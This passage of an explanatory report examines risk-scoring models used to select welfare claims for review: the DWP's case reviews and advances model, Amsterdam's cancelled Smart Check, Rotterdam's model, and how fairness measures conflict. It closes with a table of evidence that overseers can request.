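DWP's much larger programme is Targeted Case Review, whose claimants Bennett and colleagues interviewed. Its staff grew from seven in February 2022 to 3,100 in April 2024.

By March 2025 the programme had saved an estimated £581 million, including overpayments that the department thinks it prevented. This was 11 percent more than the department had expected, and comes to about £500 for each of the programme's 1.15 million reviews. But 20 percent of reviews found an error in 2024–25, below the 24 percent the department had expected.

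The National Audit Office compared that result with the random sample of claims that DWP checks to estimate fraud and error for its annual statistics. DWP found 24 percent of the sampled claims incorrect, so reviews of claims it had selected as risky found errors less often than reviews of claims picked at random.

The selection may still be useful. The random exercise counts any error of 10p or more, while the case reviews look for larger ones, and the department told the auditors that the two have different aims. A selection rule that finds fewer but bigger errors may be better value. But the comparison shows that the department lacks the evidence to tell whether the selection works. It could find out by putting a few thousand randomly chosen claims through the ordinary review, with the same staff and the same definition of an error.

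Random selection also compares better with a model here than it did for the invented agency, where only 2 percent of claims were fraudulent. If about a quarter of claims contain an error, a reviewer who picks files at random will find one in about every four files, and even a perfect model could do only about four times better. The Dutch commission on discrimination proposed replacing profiling with random checks, and the resulting drop in detection would be smallest in this sort of programme.

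DWP is now testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in November 2026 that staff will continue to make every decision and that some of the criteria will stay confidential. Sarah Healey, who now runs DWP, said it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. According to DWP, the reviews had saved £1.7 billion by then.

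The Administrative Fairness Lab, a group of researchers, objected that only 21 percent of reviews find a payment error and that earlier DWP tools had disproportionately flagged older, disabled and foreign claimants. A better model might reduce unnecessary reviews. If it raised the share of reviews that find an error from 20 to 30 percent, a million reviews would find 100,000 more errors and involve 100,000 fewer people whose claims were correct. But the objection about groups is serious, since the advances model also disproportionately flagged older and foreign claimants. The evidence on illness is mixed. The advances model was less likely to flag people who reported an illness than other people, but staff were also less likely to refuse them once it had flagged them.

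### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a welfare model, Smart Check, that would avoid the mistakes of the childcare benefits affair. Caseworkers in the city read each welfare application and send the doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements or visit people at home. The city hoped that the model would send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of real problems. The city left nationality, sex and age out of the model and tested the results for bias. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* to reconstruct what happened.

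Smart Check gave each application a score between 0 and 1 and labelled it "investigation worthy" if the score was above 0.56. The city had trained the model on past investigations, and more than half of those cases were investigation worthy. In practice, only about 7 percent of applications get a flag. A score above 0.56 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an application is more likely than not to deserve an investigation.

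What a score means depends on how common investigation-worthy cases were in the training data. If they made up half of it, the average odds there were 1 to 1. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, which is 1.27 times the average. If 7 percent of all applications deserve an investigation, the average odds among them are 7 to 93. Multiplying those odds by 1.27 gives about 9 to 93, or a probability of roughly 9 percent.

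The true figure may be well above 9 percent, because this calculation assumes that honest applicants who were not investigated resemble those who were. The investigated ones probably looked more suspicious, so a smaller share of the others would get high scores. This is the selective labels problem again, and the city could find the true probability only by investigating a sample of live applications.

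Before the pilot, tests on past cases found that the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The city corrected this by reweighting the training data, which makes some past cases count more than others as the model learns. Suppose that 60 of 100 migrants' cases in the training data were worth investigating, and 40 of 100 other people's. One common method gives migrants' cases a weight of 0.83 if they were worth investigating and 1.25 if they were not, and reverses these weights for everyone else. In the weighted data, exactly half of each group's cases are worth investigating, so the model should not learn to treat a trait as a warning sign just because it is linked to a migrant background.

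The reweighting worked on the old data. When the city tried the model on new applications, it was biased in the opposite direction and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. Smart Check also sent more applications to investigators than the caseworkers did, though the city had wanted fewer investigations. The city cancelled the project after the pilot.

One plausible reason for the reversal is that the weights corrected a pattern in the cases caseworkers had chosen to investigate. If the pattern came from how they chose, it would not exist among ordinary applicants, and the correction would push the scores of Dutch applicants too high. Another plausible reason is chance, because a flag rate of 7 percent produces only 70 flags from 1,000 applications. If 35 of these fall in each group and half are wrong, chance alone could easily make the two groups' error rates differ by 20 percentage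 points. Either way, a fairness test on old cases was not enough to predict how the model would treat new applicants.

### When fairness measures conflict

Whether a model like Smart Check is biased also depends on how one measures bias. In the example below, the model flags about 7 percent of applications, as in Amsterdam, and half of the flags are correct. The other numbers are invented, including the rate of real faults, which is twice as high in group A as in group B.

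| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with a real fault | 100 | 50 |
| Faulty applications flagged | 50 | 25 |
| Sound applications flagged | 36 | 38 |
| Share of all applications flagged | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 4% | 4% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 42% | 60% |

The model appears biased against group A when we compare how often each group is flagged, but fair when we compare how often honest people in each group are flagged. Among flagged people, it appears biased against group B, because flags on that group are much more likely to be wrong.

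Better engineering can't remove this conflict as long as faults are more common in one group and the model makes mistakes. The measures are linked by simple arithmetic:

share of sound applications flagged = share of faulty applications flagged × (faulty ÷ sound applications) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags)

For group A this is 0.5 × (100 ÷ 900) × (36 ÷ 50), and for group B it is 0.5 × (50 ÷ 950) × (38 ÷ 25), both of which come to 4 percent. Faults are more common in group A, so the middle term differs between the groups, and at least one of the other three measures must differ too. To make flags on group B as reliable as flags on group A while still catching half of B's faults, the model would have to flag only 18 sound applications in group B, or 1.9 percent. Honest people in group A would then be about twice as likely to face an investigation as those in group B.

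The British figures contain the same conflict. The advances model's flags are about as reliable for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, but an honest non-UK national is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest UK national. The model is therefore fair by the first measure and unfair by the second. DWP says in its assessment that the disparity needs further action, while the IMA was satisfied with the safeguards.

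An agency therefore has to decide which measure matters most, and the choice should depend on what a flag does to people. If a flag takes up an honest person's time, worries her or costs her money, the natural measure is the share of honest people flagged, which is her chance of being harmed in this way. The reliability of flags matters more to an investigator, who may start to doubt everybody in a group, or nobody, depending on what she usually finds. Amsterdam concentrated on whether wrong flags fell evenly on different groups, a defensible choice for a welfare office. An agency that chooses after seeing the results can nearly always find a measure by which its model looks fair. All these measures also depend on knowing which applications have a real fault, so selective labels can distort them.

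### Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to reinvestigate. It scored about 30,000 recipients, using 315 facts about each. The city stopped using the model after the local court of audit criticised it. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and its training data, which made its own audit possible, and published the results with the magazine *Wired* in 2023.

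With a working copy, the journalists could change one fact about an imaginary person, keep everything else the same, and see what happened to the score. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised it. DWP's published averages can show that its model flags foreigners more often, but not which facts about them cause the difference.

Such a test shows how a fact affects the score, but not whether the fact predicts an error. Changing one fact can also produce a very unlikely case, such as a recent immigrant with 30 years of local work history. But the test would quickly settle the question that the IMA looked into, because an auditor could change the facts most closely tied to nationality and publish how much the scores changed, without listing the facts.

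### What an overseer should ask for

A committee, court or regulator needs a few pieces of information to judge a queue of risk-scored cases, and most of them would be of little use to a fraudster.

| What to ask for | Why |
|---|---|
| The number of people scored, flagged and found at fault each year | DWP published a ratio of 2.9 but not these numbers, so nobody can say how many honest people it flagged |
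| Results from a random sample, with the weighting explained | The calculation DWP described for its advances model can't produce a ratio above 2 |
| A comparison with random selection that uses the same staff and the same definition of an error | DWP's case reviews found fewer errors than its random checks, but the two counted errors differently |
| The share of bad cases in the training data and among live cases | More than half of Amsterdam's training cases deserved an investigation, so a score of 0.56 meant much less on live applications |
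| A second opinion on a sample of refusals and approvals | DWP counts a flag as correct whenever a member of staff refuses the request |
| Error rates by group, on a measure chosen beforehand | DWP's test passed the figures for couples, whose flags were right about a quarter as often as those for single people |
| Results from a pilot on live cases before the full launch | The bias in Smart Check reversed when the city moved from old cases to new ones |
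| The slowest delays as well as the median | A one-day median could hide long waits for people who have no money |
| Access to the model, with freedom to publish the test results | Journalists could test Rotterdam's model fact by fact, while the IMA could give the public only its assurance |

The overseer should also ask what result would make the agency stop. Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check when the pilot showed uneven errors and more investigations. DWP found large disparities in a model that had saved less than £5 million, and decided to retrain it and keep using it. Both decisions could be reasonable, because a one-day delay to a DWP loan is a smaller harm than a welfare investigation in Amsterdam. But DWP did not publish a limit in advance, so MPs can't tell how bad the figures would have to be before DWP turned the model off.
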